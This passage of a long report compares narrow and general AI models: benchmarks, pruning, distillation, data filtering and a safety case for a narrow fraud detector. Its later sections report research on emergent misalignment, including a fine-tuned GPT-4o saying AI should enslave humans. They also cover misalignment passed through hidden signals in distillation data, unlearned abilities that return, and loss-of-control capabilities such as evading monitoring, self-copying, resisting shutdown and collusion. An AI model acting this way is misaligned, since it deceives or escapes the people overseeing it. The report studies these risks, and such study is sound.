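Tests of medically trained models have been less favourable to specialists. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma-27B often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The researchers warn that the models differed in age and scale, so the result can't show that medical training is useless. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) partly addresses the difference in scale by comparing only small models, and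 the general ones tended to beat the medical ones.

### A company's own task

A company usually wants help with something much narrower than medicine, and it may have records that no general model has seen. Small specialists have some of their best results against frontier models in such cases. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) tested whether models could judge the quality of management research. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model tuned on traces of the field's past evaluations, was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the best frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 41.6% for the majority vote of human experts.

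Different prompts helped the frontier models only modestly, so they probably lacked information rather than clear instructions. Small size doesn't explain the result either, since GPT-4.1, a much larger general-purpose model, reached 55.0% after tuning for the same task. Because the frontier models had no such training, the comparison is a good measure of how much the records helped, but not of which model design is better.

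*Salesforce Koa* (2026) reports a smaller gain on work that many businesses do. Salesforce took an open model with 120 billion parameters and trained it further to operate business software. On simulated customer-management tasks, the resulting model, Koa, succeeded 87% of the time, against 79% for the untuned model and 82% for GPT-4.1. But OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, more than a year before Koa, and Koa only matched Nemotron Ultra, a newer general model with 550 billion parameters.

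Whether a specialist model wins can depend entirely on which general model it is compared with. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) tested how well models spot signs of anxiety in social media posts. The specialist, a tuned model with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.812, just above GPT-5.6 Luna's 0.806 and clearly below Claude Sonnet 5's 0.846.

Test settings can matter as much. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that small tuned models rival frontier ones at relation extraction (finding facts in a text, such as who employs whom). The frontier models received no worked examples and could write at most 64 tokens, or about 50 words. These settings are realistic for a company that wants quick, cheap answers, but the token limit leaves a model little room to reason before it replies.

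The test closest to the insurer's work is *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which covers administrative jobs in healthcare. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on examples of completed tasks raised its success rate from 17% to 40%. The test set had only 35 tasks, so the gain was from 6 successes to 14, and the specialist still failed most of the tasks.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes how another company replaced a collection of self-hosted models with one 32-billion-parameter model, tuned on requests from its more than 200 internal applications. The model now handles 116 million requests a month. A few teams went back to what they had used before because they needed agents with frontier-level abilities. The tuned model specializes in that company's work, but it is broader than the separate models it replaced.

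### What decides the winner

Specialist models have their largest and most lasting leads over general ones when the input isn't ordinary language. A chess position or a scan has its own structure, and a network designed for that structure starts with an advantage. When the task is reading and writing prose, a general model has already trained on more text than most specialist models ever will.

Automatic scoring also helps specialist models. Stockfish can grade any chess move and a computer can run any program, so developers can generate practice material without paying people to mark it. But developers of general models can use the same scoring. OpenAI improved o3's programming through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Programming is valuable enough to justify that effort for a general model, but expert chess may not be.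 A specialist's advantage is therefore safer on tasks that are easy to score but that large developers have little reason to pursue, or on tasks for which only the specialist's owner has the records.

General models have the advantage, however, when a task needs broad background knowledge. A model that sorts claims into six categories may never need to understand plumbing, but one that answers a customer's letter might need to understand plumbing, tenancy law and sarcasm in the same paragraph.

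How long a specialist model keeps its lead depends partly on the next general model, and new releases don't improve equally at every task. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 scored almost the same on business tasks as the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and suggested that training aimed at software engineering may not carry over to such work. The owner of a specialist model can also start again from a newer model. In NVIDIA's tests, lightly tuning the stronger model gave better results than heavily tuning the weaker one, so switching can be worthwhile even if it means giving up earlier training.

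Of the insurer's four components, the letter writer looks best suited to a general model. The fraud detector is the strongest candidate for a specialist, because it works from structured records and the insurer owns years of past claims. Its scoring is still imperfect, because the insurer knows which frauds it caught but not which it missed. The cost estimator could be a specialist or a general model, depending on how many local repair prices the insurer has collected. The document reader needs less background knowledge than the letter writer, but a specialist could still fail on a strange enough invoice.

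### A general model that calls a specialist

A buyer can also use both. A general model can call a specialist as a tool, sending it an input in an agreed format and using the result in its answer. If someone asks a chatbot for the best move in a chess position, the chatbot can write the position in standard notation, pass it to Stockfish and report the move that comes back. Its recommendation will be as good as Stockfish's if it copied the position correctly.

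The explanation may not be as good as the move. Stockfish returns only moves and numerical evaluations, so the general model has to work out the reasons itself. Queen has a similar weakness, even though its two parts are much more closely connected. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade how well each model used chess concepts, from 1 to 5. Queen was the strongest player of the three models but scored lowest, at 2.76, against 3.30 for Gemini and 3.61 for Sol, which was grading its own work.

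The chess component is also harder to replace in Queen than in a chatbot with Stockfish. Queen's language model reads Leela's internal layers through connections that the researchers trained for that purpose, so a different chess network would need new training. The chatbot exchanges only a position and a move with Stockfish, so any engine that accepts the same notation could replace Stockfish.

Some of the results credited to general models come partly from tool use. OpenAI trained o1 to write and run code in a secure environment, and o3 used the same ability to test its olympiad programs. A compiler and a processor are very narrow tools, but they execute a program exactly, whereas a language model can only predict what the program would do. The tool can also be another language model. The O'Reilly essay describes Terminus-4B, a small model that larger models can use for command-line work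 without losing capability.

The weak point is that the general model has to decide whether to call the specialist tool. An insurer's general model might classify a claim as plausible and draft the letter without calling the fraud detector. The detector's accuracy would then make no difference. The insurer can avoid this by having ordinary software send every claim to the detector before the general model processes it.

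## How narrow models are made, and what narrowing removes

A developer who wants a model for one task can train a new network on that task alone or start from a general-purpose model and narrow it. Either way, the developer wants the model to do its task well and to have little ability at anything else. Researchers have measured task performance far more often than they have checked whether other abilities are absent, and the two aims sometimes conflict.

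### Training on one task from scratch

An insurer could train a fraud detector on past claims and its investigators' verdicts, starting from random parameter values. The detector would then have no earlier abilities to remove.

This approach can fail if the task depends on simpler skills that the narrow data doesn't teach. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, devised an artificial task to study the problem. Each input is a row of ones and zeros. The first few are control bits, which select a subtask, and the rest are task bits. Each control bit has its own set of task bits. When a control bit is on, the correct answer is the parity of its task bits, which is 1 if they include an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Suppose control bit A governs the first three task bits, control bit B governs the next three, and the six task bits are 101100:

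- If only A is on, the network has to check 101. There are two ones, so the answer is 0.
- If only B is on, it has to check 100. There is a single one, so the answer is 1.
- If both are on, it has to check all six bits. There are three ones, so the answer is 1.

A network that can already do A and B separately only has to combine their answers, 0 and 1, which again include an odd number of ones. A network trained only on examples with both bits on must find all six relevant positions at once, because the training data doesn't show which task bits matter.

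The main experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit governed four task bits, so the composite task, with every control bit on, depended on 16 task bits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Only a fifth of the examples were composite, but 27 of the networks learned the composite task within two billion samples, usually within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within the same limit.

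The successful networks may have computed the four simple parities in their first layer and combined them in their second. Networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer to match the larger networks' parameter count didn't help. But the one-layer networks still learned faster from the mixture than from composite examples alone, so combining parities across layers can't be the whole explanation.

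If real skills build on each other like this, a developer might have to train a general model first to get a good specialist. But Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad body of text. Parity is also unusual because partial learning does not improve performance. A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still does no better than guessing, whereas a fraud detector that has only learned to spot inflated invoices is already somewhat useful, and training can build on that.

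### Fine-tuning and distillation

A developer can fine-tune a general model by adjusting all of its parameters, or by freezing them and training a small added set, called an adapter. Either method is often enough to improve performance, but fine-tuning is a poor way to remove abilities. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model. A little further training can bring those abilities back.

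Distillation trains a separate, smaller model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The developer gives the teacher many inputs from the task, records the probability it assigns to each possible output, and trains the student to match those probabilities. For a photograph of a damaged roof, the teacher might assign 70% to hail, 25% to wind and 5% to fire, which gives the student more information than the single label "hail" would. If the student starts from random parameters, it can learn only from the examples the developer chose.

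Distillation is useful for removing abilities as well as for saving money. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, but Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a few steps of fine-tuning can reverse it. When they trained a student model with random parameters to imitate the unlearned model, the student acquired the wanted behaviour without the unwanted abilities. They also developed a version that needs less compute, in which the student starts as a copy of the unlearned model with random noise added to its parameters.

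### Pruning and recovery

Pruning deletes parts of a trained network. The developer divides the parameters into groups, such as all the connections into and out of one artificial neuron, estimates how much each group matters to the task, and deletes the least important groups. The developer then usually trains the remaining network on the task to repair the damage, a step called recovery training.

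Michaud and colleagues measured importance with an ablation score:

s_g = | E[L(θ) − L(θ without g)] |

Here θ is the full set of parameters, g is one group, and L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's predictions get worse. E is the average over examples of the wanted task. The score is the size of the change in average loss when the group is switched off. Testing every group in a large model takes too long, so for language models they estimated the scores from the slope of the loss, which they had to calculate only once.

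A developer can also prepare a network for pruning with a group-lasso penalty:

R(θ) = Σ_g √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²)

The expression under the root covers the n parameters in one group, and the sum runs over all groups. A group with two parameters, 3 and 4, adds 5 to the penalty. During training the network minimises L + λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shrinking a group from 1 to 0 lowers the penalty as much as shrinking it from 5 to 4, so training keeps pushing weak groups all the way to zero. Groups that matter to the task survive because deleting them would raise the loss L by more than it would lower λR.

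Michaud and colleagues tried this on parity networks that had learned two unrelated composite tasks, aiming to keep one and remove the other. With ordinary pruning, the unwanted task often partly returned after a little more training, because the same neurons had served both tasks. The tasks were more entangled in some networks than in others, depending on the random starting values. In the network they present in detail, training with the penalty before pruning let them delete more neurons, and the unwanted task did not return.

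They then compared methods on more natural data. Small networks pruned from a general digit-reader needed fewer examples to learn to recognise only the even handwritten digits than distilled networks or networks trained from scratch. For language, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to predict the next token in files of Python code. Pruning followed by recovery training again needed less data to reach a given loss at a given size than training from scratch or distilling from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison doesn't count the data originally used to train Llama-3.2-1B, which is reasonable for a developer who can download the model but would mislead one who had to build it. Pruning and retraining seemed more efficient here without the group-lasso penalty.

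Pruning the parts of the model with the lowest scores worked better at first than pruning random parts, but the gap closed during recovery training. Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that there was no separate set of Python neurons to keep, at least none that their scores could identify. But for one of the two kinds of component they pruned, the estimated scores had almost no correlation with the true ablation scores (0.05, compared with 0.80 for neurons).

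In other experiments, the choice of which neurons to remove mattered a great deal before retraining. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam et al., 2026) pruned models that were already specialised for mathematics or programming. Removing the neurons least relevant to the task consistently did less harm than removing random ones, and removing the most relevant 10% destroyed performance. These results are compatible with Michaud's, because enough retraining may compensate for a bad choice. But retraining has limits, as shown by a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters that fell from 94% to 58% accuracy after losing about 35% of the neurons in its pruned layers. Fine-tuning brought it back only to 74%.

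### What a pruned model can still do

Michaud and colleagues did not test whether their Python models had lost other abilities, which they acknowledge as a limitation. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) tested this in a mixture-of-experts network. Each layer of such a network contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Jha removed half of the 256 experts in every layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, keeping those most active on a sample that was mostly code.

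| Measure | Full model | Half the experts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 36 billion | 19 billion |
| Perplexity on code | 5.38 | 5.49 |
| Perplexity on general chat | 5.20 | 12.00 |
| Problems solved, HumanEval+ | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| Problems solved, MBPP+ | 77.2% | 72.8% |

Perplexity is roughly the number of next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It rose by 2% on code and by 131% on general chat. The small gain on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, is noise, but the drop on MBPP+, another set, is statistically significant. Selecting experts at random failed badly in both model families Jha tested, and the best selection method for one family did much worse on the other.

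Pruning therefore damaged the other abilities without removing them, since a perplexity of 12 on ordinary conversation still reflects a good deal of knowledge about language. Perplexity is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Jha found that a model with a quarter of its experts predicted code better than one with three-eighths, yet solved 7 percentage points fewer HumanEval+ problems. Michaud's Python comparison also warrants caution because it measured prediction, not whether the model could write working programs.

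Recovery training strongly affects which abilities a pruned model ends up with. *ShortOPD* (2026) reports tests on a compressed 4-billion-parameter model in which researchers left one subject at a time out of the recovery material. The model scored 62.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the material included mathematics and 8.0% when it did not. Leaving out code reduced one programming score to 0.6%. A developer who wanted a narrow model could therefore retrain the pruned network only on the intended task.

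But that might make the specialist worse at its own job. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) found that pruning harms a model's ability to follow instructions before anything else. Recovery training on general or mixed material worked somewhat better than training on the target subject alone, even when the test covered only that subject. The differences were small, but they suggest that a developer who wants the best possible specialist has a reason to restore some general ability too.

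### Leaving a subject out of training

A developer worried about a particular ability can try to keep a model from acquiring it by filtering the training data. The result is still a general-purpose model that lacks knowledge of one subject, rather than a narrow model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They aimed to keep the models from learning a body of biological knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. A program first flags every document that contains at least two listed keywords. A small classifier then checks the flagged documents and removes those that are really about the unwanted subject. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The two-stage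 filter required less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on a test of the subject designed to prevent lucky guesses, and they showed no noticeable loss in other areas. When retrained on the subject, they learned it far more slowly than models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. The filtered models could still answer questions on the subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer, because filtering had removed the facts but not the general ability to read and use a text. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore regain some of the missing knowledge.

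Filtering whole documents is crude, because a news story about a refugee camp may contain one sentence on the symptoms of a disease, and the filter has to keep or discard the entire story. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as the unwanted subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on medical entrance and licensing questions. It lost a little ability in biology and no detectable ability in more distant subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion parameters is very small compared with a frontier model.

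All filtering depends on labels, and labelling billions of documents accurately is hard. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the unwanted documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are unwanted. A more lenient setting would discard fewer harmless documents but miss more unwanted ones.

### Confining a skill to removable parts

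Shilov and colleagues propose letting the model learn the unwanted subject in a part of the network that the developer can delete. They reserve a few neurons and other components for the subject, in this case biology, and then treat three kinds of training example differently:

1. If an example is labelled as biology, training adjusts only the reserved parameters.
2. If an example is labelled as something else, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
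3. If the label is uncertain, training can adjust everything.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. The method tolerates labelling mistakes well because, once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, training on unlabelled biology articles mostly changes those parameters too. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but the model learned general knowledge 6% more slowly.

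Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their networks have a core that is always on, plus four small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 combinations. A company could turn on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Training a separate filtered model for just five of those combinations would have required five times as much training.

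A compute ratio measures the remaining ability. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. When half the training data had no labels, the modular model scored 0.60 on the subjects whose modules were off, and a conventionally filtered model scored 0.85. Even the modular model kept considerable ability, probably because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science. With complete labels, modular models scored close to filtered ones at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed more ability as size increased.

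Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a harmful skill from a useful one if the two overlap heavily. They also haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a similar method to reinforcement learning, a common part of that later training. When researchers detect an unintended behaviour, they direct the resulting training adjustment into an adapter they can switch off.

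Removing knowledge from a finished model takes less compute than any of this, since it needs no new pre-training, but the results are harder to trust. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) found that knowledge that seems to be gone in single-question tests often reappears over a longer conversation. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that tests on a model alone can't establish that knowledge is gone from a whole system, which may also include memory and search tools and receive future updates.

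### When narrow training changes everything else

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also add unwanted behavior outside that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

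The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for a security class. The flawed code alone can't explain the change, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters. Later experiments found a similar effect after training on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

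Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that the eight questions were chosen for their interesting results, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. In their tests, the misalignment appeared late in training, and stopping early avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because the model they tracked was still improving at the task when misalignment appeared. Both groups may be right about their own models, in which case a developer would have to check each new model.

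Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. The apparent ease of reversing it largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that compares each fine-tuned model with a version trained on harmless data, reports that researchers still don't agree on why narrow data has such broad effects.

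An insurer is unlikely to train a model on sabotaged code, but it might fine-tune a letter-writing model on thousands of its old letters, some of which misled customers about what their policies covered. Nobody has shown that this would cause wider misalignment, but it resembles the experiments closely enough to justify testing the model on tasks other than writing letters.

Distillation can pass misalignment from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a teacher model on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it generate only sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained a student model on the rest. The student could still become misaligned, even though a person reading its training data would have seen only harmless lists of numbers.

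## The safety case for a single narrow system

Suppose the narrowing has worked, and an insurer owns a fraud detector that can score claims and do nothing else. The argument that it is safer than a general-purpose model has four premises:

1. An AI system needs broad abilities to escape human control.
2. People can specify, test and monitor a bounded task more completely than an open-ended one.
3. A system that lacks a dangerous ability cannot supply it to someone who wants to misuse it.
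4. A narrow system is available for the jobs that matter.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a popular version of this argument in *The New York Times* in 2025. According to his *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, the essay cited Waymo's self-driving cars and Google DeepMind's work as good examples and urged the industry to build "narrow, specialized A.I. tools" instead of concentrating on one-size-fits-all language models. He also praised DeepMind's AlphaFold in an interview with Communications of the ACM. Marcus complains that chatbots make things up and, as Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports, that nobody can really align them, or make them reliably do what people intend. AlphaFold and Waymo each fit some of the four premises much better than others.

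### Losing control takes broad abilities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about which abilities a system would need for this. The report's seven candidates include carrying out long-term plans, deceiving people, recognising when it is being tested, evading monitoring and copying itself. A fraud detector that turns a claims record into a number has none of the seven.

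Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system needs three properties to pose a catastrophic risk: intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it), affordances (the actions open to it) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that removing any one would therefore avoid most of the risk. A developer can limit a system's intelligence by training it on data for one task, and its affordances by letting it act only within its specialty, such as driving a car.

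A narrow system can still have goals. By one definition, a chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A classifier trained only to estimate probabilities has no such preference, but one trained to put twice as much weight on one category as on another does. An insurer might train its fraud detector this way if a missed fraud costs more than a false alarm. The detector would then be slightly goal-directed, and its safety would depend on the limits on what it knows and can do. Chess suggests that such limits can be enough. Stockfish plays far better than any person, but it cannot make plans about its power switch because the switch isn't part of a chess position.

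Bengio, Cohen and colleagues conclude only that some narrow agents might be safe to operate. They warn that narrowing an agent cannot eliminate the risk, and that several narrow systems might collude.

The premise is weakest for software. A system that knew only how to break into computers might be able to disable monitoring and copy itself without knowing anything about biology or law. Even a computer worm, a simple program that copies itself from machine to machine, can spread beyond its author's control. People can usually stop a worm by repairing the flaw it exploits, but a system that could keep finding new flaws would be harder to stop. Otherwise, the premise has support even from people who think narrow AI is dangerous. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that loss of control depends on artificial general intelligence.

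How much this improves safety depends on how likely loss of control was in the first place. The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds loss-of-control scenarios weakly plausible, but plausible enough to justify continued monitoring. Some experts call catastrophic outcomes implausible, while others take human extinction seriously. Narrow systems also give no protection against passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. For example, an insurer could let a narrow detector decide every claim.

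### A bounded task is easier to test

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) gives the fullest defence of this premise. Using examples from policing, it argues that building a narrow tool forces developers to do much of the safety work. To train a tool that predicts whether someone will reoffend, a developer has to define the task, collect cases with known outcomes and measure the errors. An auditor can then compare the error rates for different ethnic groups. Because the tool uses a fixed set of inputs, the auditor can also change the value of one, such as the number of previous arrests, and see how the score changes. The output is a single score, so a police force can specify where the tool's contribution ends and an officer's responsibility begins.

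None of this carries over easily to a general-purpose model that summarises a witness statement. A statement has many correct summaries, and a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The model may show bias by describing one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", which comparing error rates would not reveal. The model will explain its conclusions if an officer asks, but Relins and Birks cite experiments in which such explanations often omitted the factors that had determined the answer.

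Testing by random sampling also works better on a bounded task. If a tester draws n cases at random from the work a system will do and finds no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 cases without a failure, that limit is one in a thousand. The calculation holds only if the test cases resemble the real ones. An insurer testing a claims system can draw cases from recent claims, but the supplier of a general-purpose model cannot sample uses that its customers have not yet thought of.

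A narrow system is also easier for a person to oversee. A claims handler who sees a fraud score of 0.87 can add information the detector didn't have, such as a flood on the customer's street. If a general-purpose model writes two persuasive pages recommending refusal, the handler may have to review the whole claim to find what the model left out, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Relins and Birks therefore call it incoherent to expect both the full time savings and meaningful oversight. That is a little strong, since checking a figure against an invoice takes less time than finding the invoice, but omissions are hard to spot.

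They also classify a system by the model it was built on, and add that one general-purpose step makes a whole chain general-purpose. This seems too strict, because their objections about accuracy and bias mostly concern free text. If an insurer's software discards everything in a general-purpose model's reply except a fraud score, an auditor can measure the score's errors as easily as those of a small network. The rule makes more sense for explanations, because a customer who reaches a proprietary model through an API cannot examine its internals. It also makes sense for updates, because the supplier may change the model after the auditor has tested it.

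A thoroughly tested component can still be part of a dangerous system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) separates reliability from safety, drawing on system safety, the engineering discipline that studies accidents in complex systems. A highly accurate facial recognition system can help a government persecute a minority. An unreliable weather forecast may not endanger an aircraft, because pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. For Dobbe, safety is a property of the whole arrangement of software, people and procedures, so no model, narrow or general, is safe on its own.

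Dobbe nevertheless favours simpler models for many safety-critical uses. The strength of steel limits what bridge engineers can build, but software has no such physical limit, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the program should or shouldn't do. System-safety researchers call this the curse of flexibility, and Dobbe considers general-purpose AI an extreme case of it. A narrow model makes the rest of the system easier to design safely, but engineers still have to do that work.

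Waymo is a difficult example for this premise because driving is a single task with an open-ended range of situations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out, for example, that a car that has learned to drive safely among people may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which may behave differently. Complete testing therefore requires a limited range of situations as well as a limited task. The fraud detector falls between chess and driving because claims arrive on a standard form, but fraudsters keep changing what they write.

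### Dangers that need no generality

Almost by definition, a system cannot supply an ability it lacks. But an ability that seems absent may only be hidden, as pruning and unlearning experiments have shown. A dangerous ability may also be the one the system was built to have. Transformer argues that narrow expertise in a dangerous field is enough for a disaster. An expert with bad intentions could use a model with powerful biological abilities to develop a weapon, even if the model could not hold a conversation.

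*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk that narrow systems don't pose. That is hard to reconcile with a survey described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The researchers assessed 57 leading tools in detail. Of those they classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, so their developers can't reliably withdraw them. A tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how accessible it was, which suggests that developers were not guarding the riskier tools more closely.

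A developer could list beforehand the tasks of a system that only designs proteins, but that would not make the system harmless. Counting adaptable biological models as general-purpose, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does with AlphaFold 3, is therefore not enough to defend the claim. The survey doesn't show that AlphaFold, Marcus's example, is dangerous, but its results mean that being narrow and scientifically useful is no evidence of safety in that field.

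Narrowness may still reduce the number of people who can do harm. Someone needs training to use a specialised biological tool and understand its output, while a general-purpose chatbot can explain each step to a beginner. The *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes between two aims, keeping such abilities away from novices and preventing models from advancing weapons development. Narrow tools help with the first but offer little protection against an expert, so developers also need other measures, such as restricting who can use a tool and screening its output.

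The same problem is even clearer in computer security. A program that only finds flaws in other programs is narrow, but its list of flaws is as useful to a criminal who exploits them as to an engineer who repairs them. Its developers could not remove the dangerous ability without making the program useless, because finding flaws is all it does.

Most harm from narrow systems has been more ordinary than this. Thousands of people can be refused a mortgage because of one bad assumption in a credit-scoring model, even if the model can only return a number. Relins and Birks, who prefer narrow tools, concede that the record of such tools in criminal justice is poor. They cite a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which reported that software for predicting reoffending was biased against Black people. Being narrow did not prevent the bias, but it made the bias easier to demonstrate,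 because the software gave each person a score that journalists could compare with what that person later did.

### Whether a narrow system exists for the job

A safe narrow system is of little use to someone whose work it cannot do. Relins and Birks recommend that public services choose a narrow tool wherever one can solve the problem and the service has the data, methods and expertise to build it. They admit that often no such tool will be viable, because the training data doesn't exist, the task is too new or development would cost too much. An agency that uses a general-purpose model should document why it had to.

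For the police they go further and recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose models until researchers develop ways to evaluate them for particular police tasks. Where no narrow tool exists, their safer option is therefore to continue without AI. They acknowledge that this has a drawback, because officers spend much of their time on paperwork. The uses that governments promote include drafting reports and summarising intelligence, which are among the hardest to reduce to a score or a category. Sorting incoming calls by urgency is a better candidate for a narrow tool, since a police force has records of past calls and knows what happened after many of them.

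Marcus's contrast avoids this difficulty by comparing systems that do different jobs. AlphaFold cannot summarise a witness statement, and a chatbot that converses well cannot be trusted to drive a taxi. The examples show that narrow systems can be extremely useful, but a fairer test would compare a narrow and a general system on the same work. Such tests have given mixed results in medicine. The systems Marcus contrasts also differ in more than scope. In the Communications of the ACM interview, he calls AlphaFold neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network with explicit symbols or rules. If AlphaFold is more dependable than a chatbot, this design may be part of the reason.

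A narrow tool can be more dangerous than a general-purpose one if it does the job worse. A hospital that chooses the less accurate of two diagnostic models because it is easier to audit will miss more disease, even though it will know the model's error rate precisely.

### Assessing a fraud detector

Most of the premises hold fairly well for the insurer's detector. Scoring claims doesn't require broad abilities, the scores are easy to check against an investigation, and insurers have the past claims needed to train a specialist. The table shows how much of the risk such a specialist removes, assuming the detector is a small network that outputs only a score.

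| Possible failure | Does narrow ability prevent it? | Evidence an assessor could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Writes malicious software or manipulates a handler in conversation | Yes | The network's design, and attempts to get anything except a score |
| Copies itself or resists shutdown | Yes | The network's design, and a rehearsal of switching it off |
| Flags honest customers | No | False-alarm rate on randomly chosen claims |
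| Wrongly flags some groups more often | No | False-alarm rates by age, district and other characteristics |
| Misses new kinds of fraud | No | Monthly results on randomly chosen claims |
| Gives low scores to carefully altered claims | No | Trials with doctored invoices and photographs |
| Handlers accept the score without thinking | No | Handlers' decisions on similar claims with and without the score |
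| The insurer uses scores to delay valid claims | No | Records of thresholds, delays and appeals |

If the detector is really a general-purpose model behind software that accepts only a number, both "yes" entries depend on that software. The assessor would have to test the software too, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

Even an accurate fraud detector can flag many innocent people. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the detector flags 90% of the frauds and 5% of the honest claims. It will flag 900 frauds and 4,950 honest claims, so about 85% of the flagged claims will be honest. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to an automatic refusal. The same detector could be used either way, which illustrates Dobbe's point about reliability and safety.

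Old investigation files are a poor source for these rates, because investigators mostly looked at claims that already seemed suspicious. A better method is to investigate a random sample of claims regardless of their scores. With the same assumptions, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 1,980 honest claims. If the detector flagged 5% of them, the assessor could be fairly confident that the true false-alarm rate was between 4% and 6%. But the sample would contain only about 20 frauds. If the detector caught 18 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The assessor would need a much larger sample to estimate the catch rate as precisely as the false-alarm rate.

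## Whether safe components make a safe whole

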